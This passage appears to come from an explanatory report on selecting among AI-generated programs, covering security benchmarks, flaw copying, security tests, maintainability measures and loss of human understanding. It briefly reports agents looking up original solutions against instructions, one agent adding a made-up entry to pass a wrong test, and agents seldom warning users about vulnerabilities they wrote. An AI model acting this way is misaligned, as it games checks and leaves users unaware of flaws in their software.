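If 30% of the agents' working programs lack the path check, a selector that uses only the test results will choose an insecure program 30% of the time. Choosing the fastest program makes this worse, because the path check takes time. If every program without the check is slightly faster than every program with it, the chosen program is secure only when all N candidates include the check, which has a probability of 0.7ᴺ. The chance of choosing an insecure program is then 51% with two candidates, 83% with five and 97% with ten.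 Real timings are noisy, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction. Preferring short programs has a similar risk. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPLASH* that secure programs are typically longer because they add checks and error handling.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in which the secure version has to be slower. They asked an agent to write Django's password-checking function. When an account has no usable password, Django still runs a fake comparison so that the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately. It worked correctly, but an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist and then target those people with fraudulent messages. A search for faster programs would tend to remove this protective delay.

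### How often working code is insecure

The password function is one of 186 tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues first released in December 2025. Each task comes from a Python project in which a developer added a feature with a vulnerability that somebody later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked agents to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. They kept a task only if the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired code passed both. The functional tests for every task therefore cannot detect the original flaw. On average, a task has 67 functional tests and between three and four security tests.

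SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a working program for 57.0% of the tasks, more than any other agent. The program was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so almost four in five of its working programs were vulnerable.

Newer models write working code much more often, but most of it is still insecure. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AuraForge* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.4% of the SusVibes tasks and that 21.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. The security company Endor Labs, which runs its own ranking based on SusVibes, tested the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and found that 84.9% of its solutions worked and 11.2% were both working and secure.

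These rates do not apply to ordinary code, because the benchmark includes only tasks in which a human developer wrote insecure code. The original developers' code would therefore score zero for security, so the benchmark cannot show that agents are less careful than people.

The security tests may also reject some secure programs. Wang and colleagues found that, on similar tasks, tests written by the projects' developers rejected 16.7% of secure solutions. Correcting for that rate would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 21.5% to about 26%, and Zhao and colleagues had already revised their tests by hand to reduce the problem. Agents can also inflate their scores by looking up the original solution. They did this, against instructions, in 16% of the 5,174 SusVibes runs in which Wang and colleagues left the projects' history and the internet accessible.

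In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied memory errors in C and C++. They traced 105 vulnerabilities in 41 projects to the changes that introduced them, then gave agents the code from just before each change and asked them to make the same change. An agent's code had to match the behaviour of the original change on the project's tests, withstand an input known to trigger the old vulnerability, and raise no new warnings in static analysis. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8%.

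The true share of secure code may be somewhat higher, because static analysis raises many false alarms. When the researchers checked 120 flagged programs by hand, they judged about half harmless, 39% risky under certain conditions and 11% definitely vulnerable.

Models do much better on small, self-contained tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. With no security instructions, it wrote working code in 84.7% of attempts and code that was both working and secure in 81.2%.

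| Tasks | Agent or model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (Zhao and colleagues) | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 21.5% | 75% |
| SecureVibeBench (Chen and colleagues) | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% |
| CWEval (Al Mamun and Uddin) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 81.2% | 4% |

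The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between 75% and 4%. In a short function, the dangerous operation is usually easy to see, while in a large project a security requirement may depend on code in several other files. Rahman and colleagues tested 12 models on 899 small tasks and found that the task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model explained 6%. Even so, frontier models did much better than the rest. On a subset of 80 tasks, 6% of the working programs from Claude Opus 5 were insecure, compared with 24–60% for the open models on the full set.

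Agents have also produced C programs with fewer memory errors than the human-written versions, as in the Wisconsin study of Linux utilities. The often-quoted figure that about 40% of AI-written code is vulnerable comes from Pearce and colleagues' early study of GitHub Copilot and is now mainly of historical interest.

### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to write secure code. Zhao and colleagues included a general reminder to do so in the instructions for their main SusVibes tests, then tried two stronger versions with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. When the agent first had to choose the likely types of weakness from a list, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When the researchers named the weakness to avoid, the shares were 15.1% and 55.4%.

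Some insecure programs became secure, but some that had been working and secure stopped working. The agent also predicted about seven types of weakness per task, when there was usually only one, and still often missed it.

Security advice can break a program, as in an example from Al Mamun and Uddin. The task was to store a value from a user in the header of a web response. An attacker who can insert a line break there can add their own header lines. With no advice, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that did not check for line breaks in any of five attempts. With descriptions of relevant weaknesses, its code blocked them, but in four of five attempts it also rejected valid input, such as a list of two preferred languages.

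Newer models still face this trade-off. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the CWEval tasks. Asking for security as well as function raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure only from 86.7% to 87.9%, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. *SecureForge* (2026) also found that models asked for secure code still wrote vulnerable code more than 13% of the time while passing unit tests.

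Some evidence is more encouraging. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested three recent agents on writing web services from scratch. All three produced substantially more working and secure programs when given one sentence asking them to follow best practices for security. Such a reminder is easy to add and worth including, but it does not show whether a particular program is secure.

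### Does a larger pool help?

Generating more candidates can improve security only if some are secure and the selector can recognise them. Rahman and colleagues found that both conditions often fail. They collected 14,495 insecure programs that passed their functional tests. For 86% of these, the same model's other attempts at the task with the same settings were all insecure too. These groups had only about three attempts each, so a larger pool would contain a secure program more often. But Al Mamun and Uddin saw a similar pattern with a much stronger model. When they asked Claude Code only for working programs, its code for six of the 48 tasks was insecure in all five sessions. The chance of getting at least one working and secure program rose only from 86.7% with one attempt to 87.5% with five.

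When a pool of six programs contained both secure and insecure working programs, a random choice was secure 54% of the time. Choosing the program with the fewest static-analysis warnings raised this only to 56%. Static analysis flagged a relevant weakness in 15% of insecure programs and 12% of secure ones, so a clean report raises the odds that a program is secure by only about 4% (0.88/0.85 ≈ 1.04).

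A second AI model was a better selector. Rahman and colleagues gave an auditing model each finished program twice, once with instructions to review its security and once with instructions to review its style. They measured how likely the model was to reproduce each piece of code under each instruction, and treated code as suspect if the model was much less likely to reproduce it in the security review. They scored each program by its most suspicious statement. The program with the lowest score was secure 74% of the time. Asking the same model whether each program was vulnerable worked equally well. The model chose a secure program about as often from two candidates as from six.

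These experiments do not show how the selected program's security changes as the number of candidates grows into the hundreds or thousands, and no study seems to. Most of the experiments measure a single attempt. *SecCodePRM* (2026) used pools of 20 candidates and found that keeping more of the top-ranked ones raised the chance that at least one was working and secure. But that chance cannot fall as more are kept, and a developer who merges one program still has to identify one that is both working and secure.

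Studies of older models suggest that a long repair loop can damage a program's security even if the first version was sound, though current models may do better. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed programs through ten rounds of changes and found that later rounds introduced vulnerabilities at a higher rate than early ones. When the instructions asked for better security, 27% of the rounds brought a net improvement, mostly in the first three. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), GPT-4o sometimes removed input validation while improving other parts of a program.

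### Existing flaws as templates

Agents read the surrounding code before they write their own, so a vulnerability that passes the check can influence later candidates. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving agents the same tasks in codebases that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

In the first experiment, agents had to add a web service to a project. The 96 tasks covered 24 services in four programming frameworks. The project was either empty or contained up to five finished services that the new one didn't depend on, in secure or insecure versions. Compared with an empty project, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing services were insecure and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

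The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a section of code that had once contained a memory error and asked each agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project either had the necessary safety check or lacked it. An attempt succeeded if the project could be built and an input known to trigger the old vulnerability no longer did so. The success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code lacked the check, and it fell by a large amount for all five agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

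The larger effect probably overstates what happens in a typical task, because the researchers chose places where the project contained closely similar code. A search had found such code for only 253 of 804 suitable vulnerabilities. But the paired design kept the task the same, which is strong evidence that the existing code caused the difference.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Asking agents to follow the project's style, a common and reasonable request, widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the web-service tasks, the warning also made agents benefit less from secure examples, so it seems to have made them copy less in general.

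The researchers worry that each copied flaw becomes a template for further ones, but they tested only a single step. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the way agents copy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of attempts with secure examples and 58% with insecure ones. Suppose that every failure leaves a vulnerability, nobody repairs any, and each new function imitates one existing function chosen at random. If a share s of the existing functions is insecure, the next one is insecure with probability

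0.09(1 − s) + 0.58s = 0.09 + 0.49s

The share stops changing when this probability equals s, which happens at 0.09/0.51, or about 18%. Copying would then raise the rate of insecure functions from 9% to about 18%, but would not spread flaws through the whole codebase. If agents instead follow the most common pattern, a codebase that starts mostly secure would settle at 9%, and one that starts mostly insecure at 58%. The experiments do not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

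### Security tests as a selection criterion

If selection improves what the check measures, developers can add security tests to the check. SecGent, the system that Al Mamun and Uddin built, does this in four steps:

1. It searches a public catalogue of 944 software weaknesses and picks the five most relevant to the task.
2. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test. It sees the specification and the five weaknesses, but no code, because none exists yet.
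3. A coding agent receives the same information, but not the tests, and writes the program.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent sees the error report and may attempt up to two repairs. The system keeps a repair only if it passes a test that failed before and doesn't fail one that passed before.

SecGent raised the share of Claude Sonnet 5.5's programs that were both working and secure from 81.2% to 92.1% on CWEval, whose own tests remained hidden. The share had already reached 89.4% with the weakness descriptions, before any tests or repairs, so test feedback added less than three points.

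The feedback also improved function more than security. Across five models, repairs made 71 programs both working and secure according to the hidden tests, and 66 of these had not worked before. Another 11 programs went from working and secure to failing at least one hidden test. One of these was meant to list the contents of a folder, but the generated test wrongly required the folder's own name in the list. The agent added a made-up entry to pass, which shows that a wrong test can cause overfitting and that a security test doesn't prevent it.

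Wang and colleagues concentrated on making the tests reliable. Their system, AuraForge, starts from a vulnerability that somebody has already fixed. An agent lists ways to attack the feature and writes tests that check whether each attack succeeds. The tests do not require a particular defence, so a program may stop an intruder by refusing or redirecting the request. AuraForge accepts a set of tests only if at least one fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the repaired code.

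The researchers compared these tests with ones written by the projects' developers, using 2,450 working programs from AI agents. The generated tests rejected 98.6% of the vulnerable programs, about the same as the developers' tests at 98.3%. But they rejected only 2.8% of the secure programs, compared with 16.7% for the developers' tests.

Tests this accurate would make a strong selector. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's working SusVibes programs were secure. If the generated tests had the same error rates on these programs, about 96% of those that passed would be secure against the attacks tested. But AuraForge needs both the vulnerable code and its repair to validate the tests, and a developer adding a new feature has neither.

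Wang and colleagues used the tests to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, instead of choosing among its programs. They trained it on solutions that had passed both functional and security tests. On SusVibes, its share of working programs rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and its share of working and secure programs rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Among working programs, the secure share rose from 16% to 21%, so most of the gain in secure programs came from writing more code that worked, and nearly four-fifths of the working programs were still vulnerable.

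Security tests have the same weakness as any other visible check. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) recommends that the tests used for evaluation not be used to write the code or to decide when to stop. It also recommends adding new tests when scores on the visible ones reach a ceiling, because passing them all is little evidence that the code can withstand attacks they don't include.

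### Finding vulnerabilities in existing code

Another reply is that AI can search finished code for vulnerabilities more cheaply and more often than people can. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review vulnerable C and C++ code that the agents had just written, they identified the relevant vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Without such a request, the agents rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

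A separate review step is therefore an easy improvement. The researchers did not ask for reviews of secure programs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The agents also missed about three in ten flaws even when they were given the answer.

AI review can also help people decide what to read. Rahman and colleagues' auditing method ranks a program's statements by how suspicious they are. In 85% of the insecure programs they examined, the vulnerable statement was among the top three. The method was much less precise on longer programs, ranking the vulnerable statement first only 29% of the time in those with 36 statements or more. Real projects have many thousands of statements.

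Larger efforts are under way to find flaws in software already in use. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gives maintainers advanced AI to secure their code. The programme uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

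AI can find many flaws without making software safer, because maintainers have to confirm each report and repair the code, and agents meanwhile keep adding new code. The most useful figure would compare the vulnerabilities repaired with those introduced in the same projects over the same period, but no such figures seem to have been published yet.

*DeepsecBench*, the hosting company Vercel's comparison of models that search for vulnerabilities, argues that defenders have a clear advantage over attackers because they know their own codebase. The top-ranked model finished its search in under four hours for about $56, so even small teams could afford to run such searches regularly. But a team that has merged its code without reading it has less of the knowledge behind this advantage. An agent can report that any customer can open a certain file, but somebody still has to know whether that file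 was meant to be public.

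## Maintainability over repeated changes

Maintainability is how easily and safely people or agents can change a program later. It is hard to select for because the check runs on the day of selection, while the problems caused by poor structure appear months later, after the team has deleted the other candidates.

Suppose the web shop needs a basket page, an invoice and a confirmation email that all show discounted prices. One candidate program has a single rounding function that all three use. Another repeats the rounding code in three places. Both show the same prices and pass the same tests, and the shop keeps the second. Later, the tax rules change. An agent updates the rounding on the page and in the email but misses the invoice, so some invoices are a cent off. The shop pays for the repair, but because it discarded the first candidate, nobody learns that it would have been cheaper to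 change.

In *Genie Tarpit*, the programmer Kent Beck distinguishes between features, what code does now, and futures, what people can get it to do later. Missing features show up quickly, because software more or less works or it doesn't, but a team can neglect futures for a while and hardly notice. Beck's impression is that agents left to themselves pile up complexity until even they can't make progress, and he says nobody knows the solution.

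In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, Nedelcu (2026) thinks the delay also affects how models learn. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, needs a reward that developers can measure immediately, but the problems caused by bad architecture take months or years to appear. Both claims are opinions from experienced programmers, without measurements to support them. Maintainers have refused working AI-written code partly because of its quality, but they judged individual changes at one point in time, and measuring maintainability requires changing the code repeatedly.

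### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its existing code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. The specifications describe only what the program must do for its users, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent sees a few examples but never the tests or their results.

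In one problem, an agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool searches only Python files at the first checkpoint, adds JavaScript and C++ at the second, and adds Go, Rust and Java at the fifth. The agent can pass every test at the first checkpoint whether it writes rules for Python throughout the program or keeps the language-specific parts separate. With the first design it will later have to rewrite much of the program twice, while with the second it only has to add a part for each new language.

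None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is harsh because a program has to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can cause it to fail every later checkpoint. Without the earlier tests, GPT 5.5 solved 28.1%. Counting only tests of behaviour stated or shown in the specification, it solved 66.8%.

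On average, the success rate on those core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2. Later checkpoints may be harder, and no agent started them from clean code, so these figures don't show how much of the decline came from poor structure.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues therefore measured the structure itself. Their first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each additional condition or loop adds 1. Every function gets a mass:

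mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

For example, a program might have nine functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each, and one with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines. The nine small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 144 together, and the large one has a mass of 72, so erosion is 72/216, or 33%. A new feature needs 12 more conditions and about 28 more lines. If the agent adds them all to the large function, its mass rises to 24 × √64 = 192, and erosion rises to 57%. If the agent writes three new functions with four conditions and nine lines each, erosion falls to 28%.

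Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that does both counts once.

The clearest example of erosion comes from a problem called forge, a command-line program for managing computing resources. In Claude Opus 4.7's first version, the main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. It read the user's options with Python's standard tool, then chose a command from a short list. The function's complexity rose at every checkpoint. By the eighth, it had 240 lines, a complexity of 92 and a mass of 1,425, up from about 80.

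The agent had replaced the standard tool with its own loop. The loop had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for when the option was followed by a space and one for when it was followed by an equals sign. A nested set of conditions after the loop handled seven kinds of resource and the commands for each. One short helper function could have replaced most of the 14 branches, but the tests did not require it because the program would have behaved the same way.

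Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

Neither measure would be a safe target. An agent could split a function with a complexity of 19 into two with a complexity of 10 and reduce its contribution to erosion to zero, even if a reader then had to study both halves to understand either. Nedelcu complains that AI already "simplifies" code this way. Duplication can also be a reasonable design. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 45%, slightly above the average for agents, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

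### Human projects, better prompts and newer models

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 versions from each project's history.

| | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 19% | 44% |
| Erosion | 34% | 68% |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |
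| Histories in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

Popularity alone does not explain why the human projects were better, since erosion was 33% in hobby projects and 37% in the most popular ones. The rates of increase are harder to compare because a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature to a small program, while a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled versions, often of a program so large that one feature hardly changes the average. Verbosity also rose in most of the human projects.

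Much of the difference between agents and people in erosion and verbosity may come from the agents' instructions. In the main experiment, the researchers told the agents to solve the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." They then gave three OpenAI models a prompt that listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 32% to 21%, close to the human average.

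Even with the prompts, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 ended with better code than it started with. At that average rate, GPT 5.5's erosion would rise from 21% back to 49% after about 20 more changes, which is not many for a program in daily use.

The prompts that made the code cleaner also lowered the share of checkpoints solved, by 2.4 points on average for the prompt against bad habits and by 3.6 for the one that asked for a plan first. Together they raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%. The paper's abstract reports an initial improvement in quality of up to a third, but its detailed results show larger reductions in erosion, of 34% to 58%.

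Newer models do not always write better-structured code. Average erosion fell from 73% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT 5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7. The *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, kept by Snorkel AI, which funds the benchmark, listed nothing newer than GPT 5.5 in October 2026, so it has no results for agents based on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The leaderboard also gives GPT 5.5 a verbosity of 27% instead of 32% and describes a longer list of wasteful patterns, so scores from different versions of the measure aren't directly comparable.

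### Does poor structure make the next change harder?

These measures matter to a developer only if they predict later problems. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well the state of the code at one checkpoint predicted the pass rate and cost at the next.

| Property of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
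| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Number of lines | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion is almost no help in predicting whether the next change will work. If the relationships are roughly linear, it accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost, compared with 25% for the number of lines. Changing the threshold for a complex function or the weight given to length made little difference. Over three to eight checkpoints, the size of the program was therefore a better warning than its structure. Erosion may do harm later, but the benchmark is too short to show it. Selecting short programs is also risky, because it can favour programs that leave out security checks.

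In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) directly measured how hard the next change was. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, they emptied the functions that the next change would affect and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the existing tests and, like the human original, still failed the tests for the next change. An agent then attempted that change on both versions.

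Across four models and four benchmarks, success was lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, equal in one and higher in three. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. On the same benchmark, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 46.3% to 38.6%, while GPT-5 improved slightly. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a conference abstract of the same work, calls the effect consistent, which is too strong for these mixed results.

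Still, the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance. The two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and in 64.3% of them the change succeeded only on the human code. Random variation between runs should have split these cases about evenly.

Unlike complexity and length, changes in how the rewritten functions handled bad input and errors partly explained which version succeeded. For instance, a human-written function might stop with an error when a setting is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. The existing tests still pass, but later code may depend on the error. When the agent had made a change of this kind, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. However, a judging model traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change, and most of the others remain unexplained.

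The human code also had two advantages that have little to do with maintainability. The tests for the later change came from projects built on that code, so they may depend on its particular behaviour. The models' training data may also have included the original code and even the later change. The gap may therefore be smaller for new software.

In principle, a developer could use the same method to select for maintainability, by having agents attempt several likely changes on every candidate and keeping the candidate on which they succeed most often. This would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 50% and 55% at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 1,560 attempts per candidate. For rates of 50% and 70%, she would need about 90. She would also have to guess which changes the software will need.

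### People working on AI-assisted code

Agents made all the later changes in these experiments. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people inherit the code. In the first phase of the trial, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned other developers to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. Of the 151 people who completed the trial, 95% were professional developers and 75 took part in the second phase.

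In the first phase, AI users had a 30.7% shorter median completion time, as expected. In the second, the researchers found no significant difference in how long the second group took, how productive they felt, how thoroughly they tested the program, or how good the final code was. If the AI users' code had been much harder to extend, the trial would probably have detected it.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave the trial a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers had to rely largely on those people's own estimates of their working time. The quality score comes from CodeScene, the lead author's employer, although he and his colleagues published their analysis plan in advance.

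The larger limitation is that the trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents became common, and a person still put each program together with an AI assistant's help. The trial is good evidence that using AI doesn't necessarily make code hard to maintain, but it didn't test programs that nobody has read.

Field data covers longer periods but makes cause and effect harder to separate. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. According to Borg and colleagues, the study covers 806 projects and finds that adoption led to a large increase in speed, along with more complexity and more static analysis warnings.

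More detailed models separate these effects from growth in code size. Projects that adopted Cursor added 1.84 times as many lines. For a given size and pace of growth, their code was 9% more complex but had no more warnings. Higher complexity and more warnings slowed later work, but complexity would have to triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel the whole gain in speed.

A 9% increase is far smaller than that. If the same proportional rule holds throughout, 9% more complexity reduces a project's speed by about 5%. The amount of code is probably the larger burden, since bigger programs have more to maintain. The comparison also can't rule out that teams adopted Cursor just as they were planning a burst of work.

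The maintenance work may fall on people other than those who gain speed from AI tools. SUFE's *AI productivity gains may come at the expense of quality and sustainability*, a university newsletter article, describes a study in which experienced contributors did 6.5% more maintenance and repair and wrote less new code after AI tools arrived. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that quality problems introduced by AI assistants often remain in production code.

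*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked code from five coding agents after projects merged it. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from human developers, so an average for "AI code" can hide the differences between agents.

### Cheaper maintenance

The best reply to these worries is that agents can also do the maintenance. If an agent can untangle a 240-line function for a few dollars, a team has less reason to insist on a clean one from the start. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, suits generate-and-select unusually well because the old program's output is the right answer for every test input. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, by Mockus, Banga and colleagues, describes a system of agents that engineers at Meta built for this work.

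The consultancy Thoughtworks says AI is most valuable for understanding, modernising and refactoring existing code. In 2026 it also tested how refactoring an agent-built program affects the cost of later changes. According to Convective's *The Maintainability Debt Nobody's Pricing Into AI-Code ROI*, the program was a new application one person had built that year. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to old systems with many authors. Thoughtworks and Convective both sell help with improving software, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that structure is worth paying for.

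How much agents help overall depends on whether they reduce the time spent maintaining code as much as the time spent writing it. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore gives an example in which each month of writing code requires 10 days of maintenance in the first year and 5 days in each year after that. If a developer works 20 days a month and maintenance begins the year after she writes the code, she has 12 months for new code in her first year, six in her second and less than four in her fifth.

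Now suppose an agent doubles the amount of code she writes in a month, but each piece takes as long to maintain as before. In the first year she produces two years' worth of code, and maintaining it takes up all of the second year. After five years, she has produced only 30% more than she would have without the agent. If the agent also halves the time needed to maintain each piece, she produces twice as much each year as she would have without it. The numbers are invented, as Shore's are, but the example shows why measuring only writing speed can mislead.

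Shafique and colleagues tried a small maintenance task on one of their AI-written Linux utilities, the indexing program ptx. The program used an old pattern-matching library that could exhaust the computer's memory. They asked an agent to replace it with RE2, a library designed to avoid this problem, using the same instructions and workflow that had produced ptx. The agent finished in about 15 minutes. It also found that RE2 didn't support the pattern syntax that two of ptx's options needed, and referred the question to a person.

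The researchers conclude that if a team keeps the specifications, tests and prompts together with the code, new staff will be able to change a program without knowing how it works inside. The trial makes this plausible for small programs, but it involved one change to a program of about 1,600 lines, and the researchers give no error counts for the new version. In the larger utilities, changes to one feature often broke another, and the agents generally noticed only when a test covered the broken behaviour.

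### Disposable code

Some developers would go further and stop maintaining code at all. Turkovic (2025) points out that a lot of software is already disposable, such as internal dashboards, scripts for a single event and trial products for a marketing campaign. A team could generate such a program, discard it after use, and generate a new one from an updated specification when needed. Erosion would never build up, because every version would start from nothing. Each new version could also benefit from any improvement in models since the last one.

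This argument is strong when applied to short-lived programs. For a program that people depend on, it works only if the specification records everything they depend on, and specifications rarely do. Shafique and colleagues found that the Linux manuals sometimes contradicted themselves, that the public tests required behaviour that no manual mentioned, and that the original programs didn't always do what their manuals said.

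They also found differences that no specification would have ruled out. The AI-written file-transfer tool tnftp drops accented letters because its manual doesn't cover character encoding. The AI-written tac, which prints a file's lines in reverse order, uses a stricter pattern syntax than the original. The stricter syntax prevented a crash and a hang, but scripts that use a pattern it rejects will stop working.

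Hyrum's law holds that, with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation promises. An agent that edits existing code leaves most of this behaviour unchanged, but one that starts from a specification has to make every choice the specification doesn't record again. If users rely on 20 such choices and the new program has an independent 95% chance of matching the old one on each, it has only a 36% chance of matching on all 20. With 50 choices, the chance is 8%.

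The web shop could run into this when it replaces its faulty discount function. The old function always took the leftover cents off the last item, and the shop's accountant has built a spreadsheet that relies on this. A regenerated function might instead divide them among the items that lost most in the rounding, as the deleted third candidate did. It would pass every test and never charge a customer a negative price, but the accountant's totals would stop matching.

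The shop could catch this by running the old and new functions on a year of past orders and comparing the results. It would have to keep the old program, which is now the only complete record of what the shop's software does. The comparison would show thousands of orders in which an amount differed by a cent, but not which of those differences fixed the old fault and which broke the spreadsheet.

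## Loss of human understanding of the code

Someone who knew why the shop's old function gave the leftover cents to the last item, and knew who relied on its totals, could sort through those differences quickly. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that this kind of knowledge, which he called the programmers' theory of the program, is the main product of programming, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

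### Naur's theory of a program

Naur, a Danish computer scientist, took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, people have a theory if they can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is written that way. When asked for a change, they can see which existing part of the program it resembles, and so where the change belongs. Naur thought no document could fully contain this knowledge, because nobody can write rules for recognising every similarity that matters.

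He based this on two cases. In the first, a group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler that another group had written. They had the full code with comments, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original group. Even so, in several of their main proposals they ignored facilities described at length in the documents, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. The original group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible but no longer useful, because so many unrelated additions had been made to it.

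The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the commented code, and couldn't think of any further document that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

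These are anecdotes, some of them second-hand, and Naur measured nothing. But they describe a failure that tests would miss.

Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people notice it is dead only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, a program that nobody has read is at least partly dead from the start. A team that writes detailed specifications and scenarios, as StrongDM's does, still knows what its software is for and how customers use it, but doesn't know why each piece of code is written the way it is.

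### What selection removes

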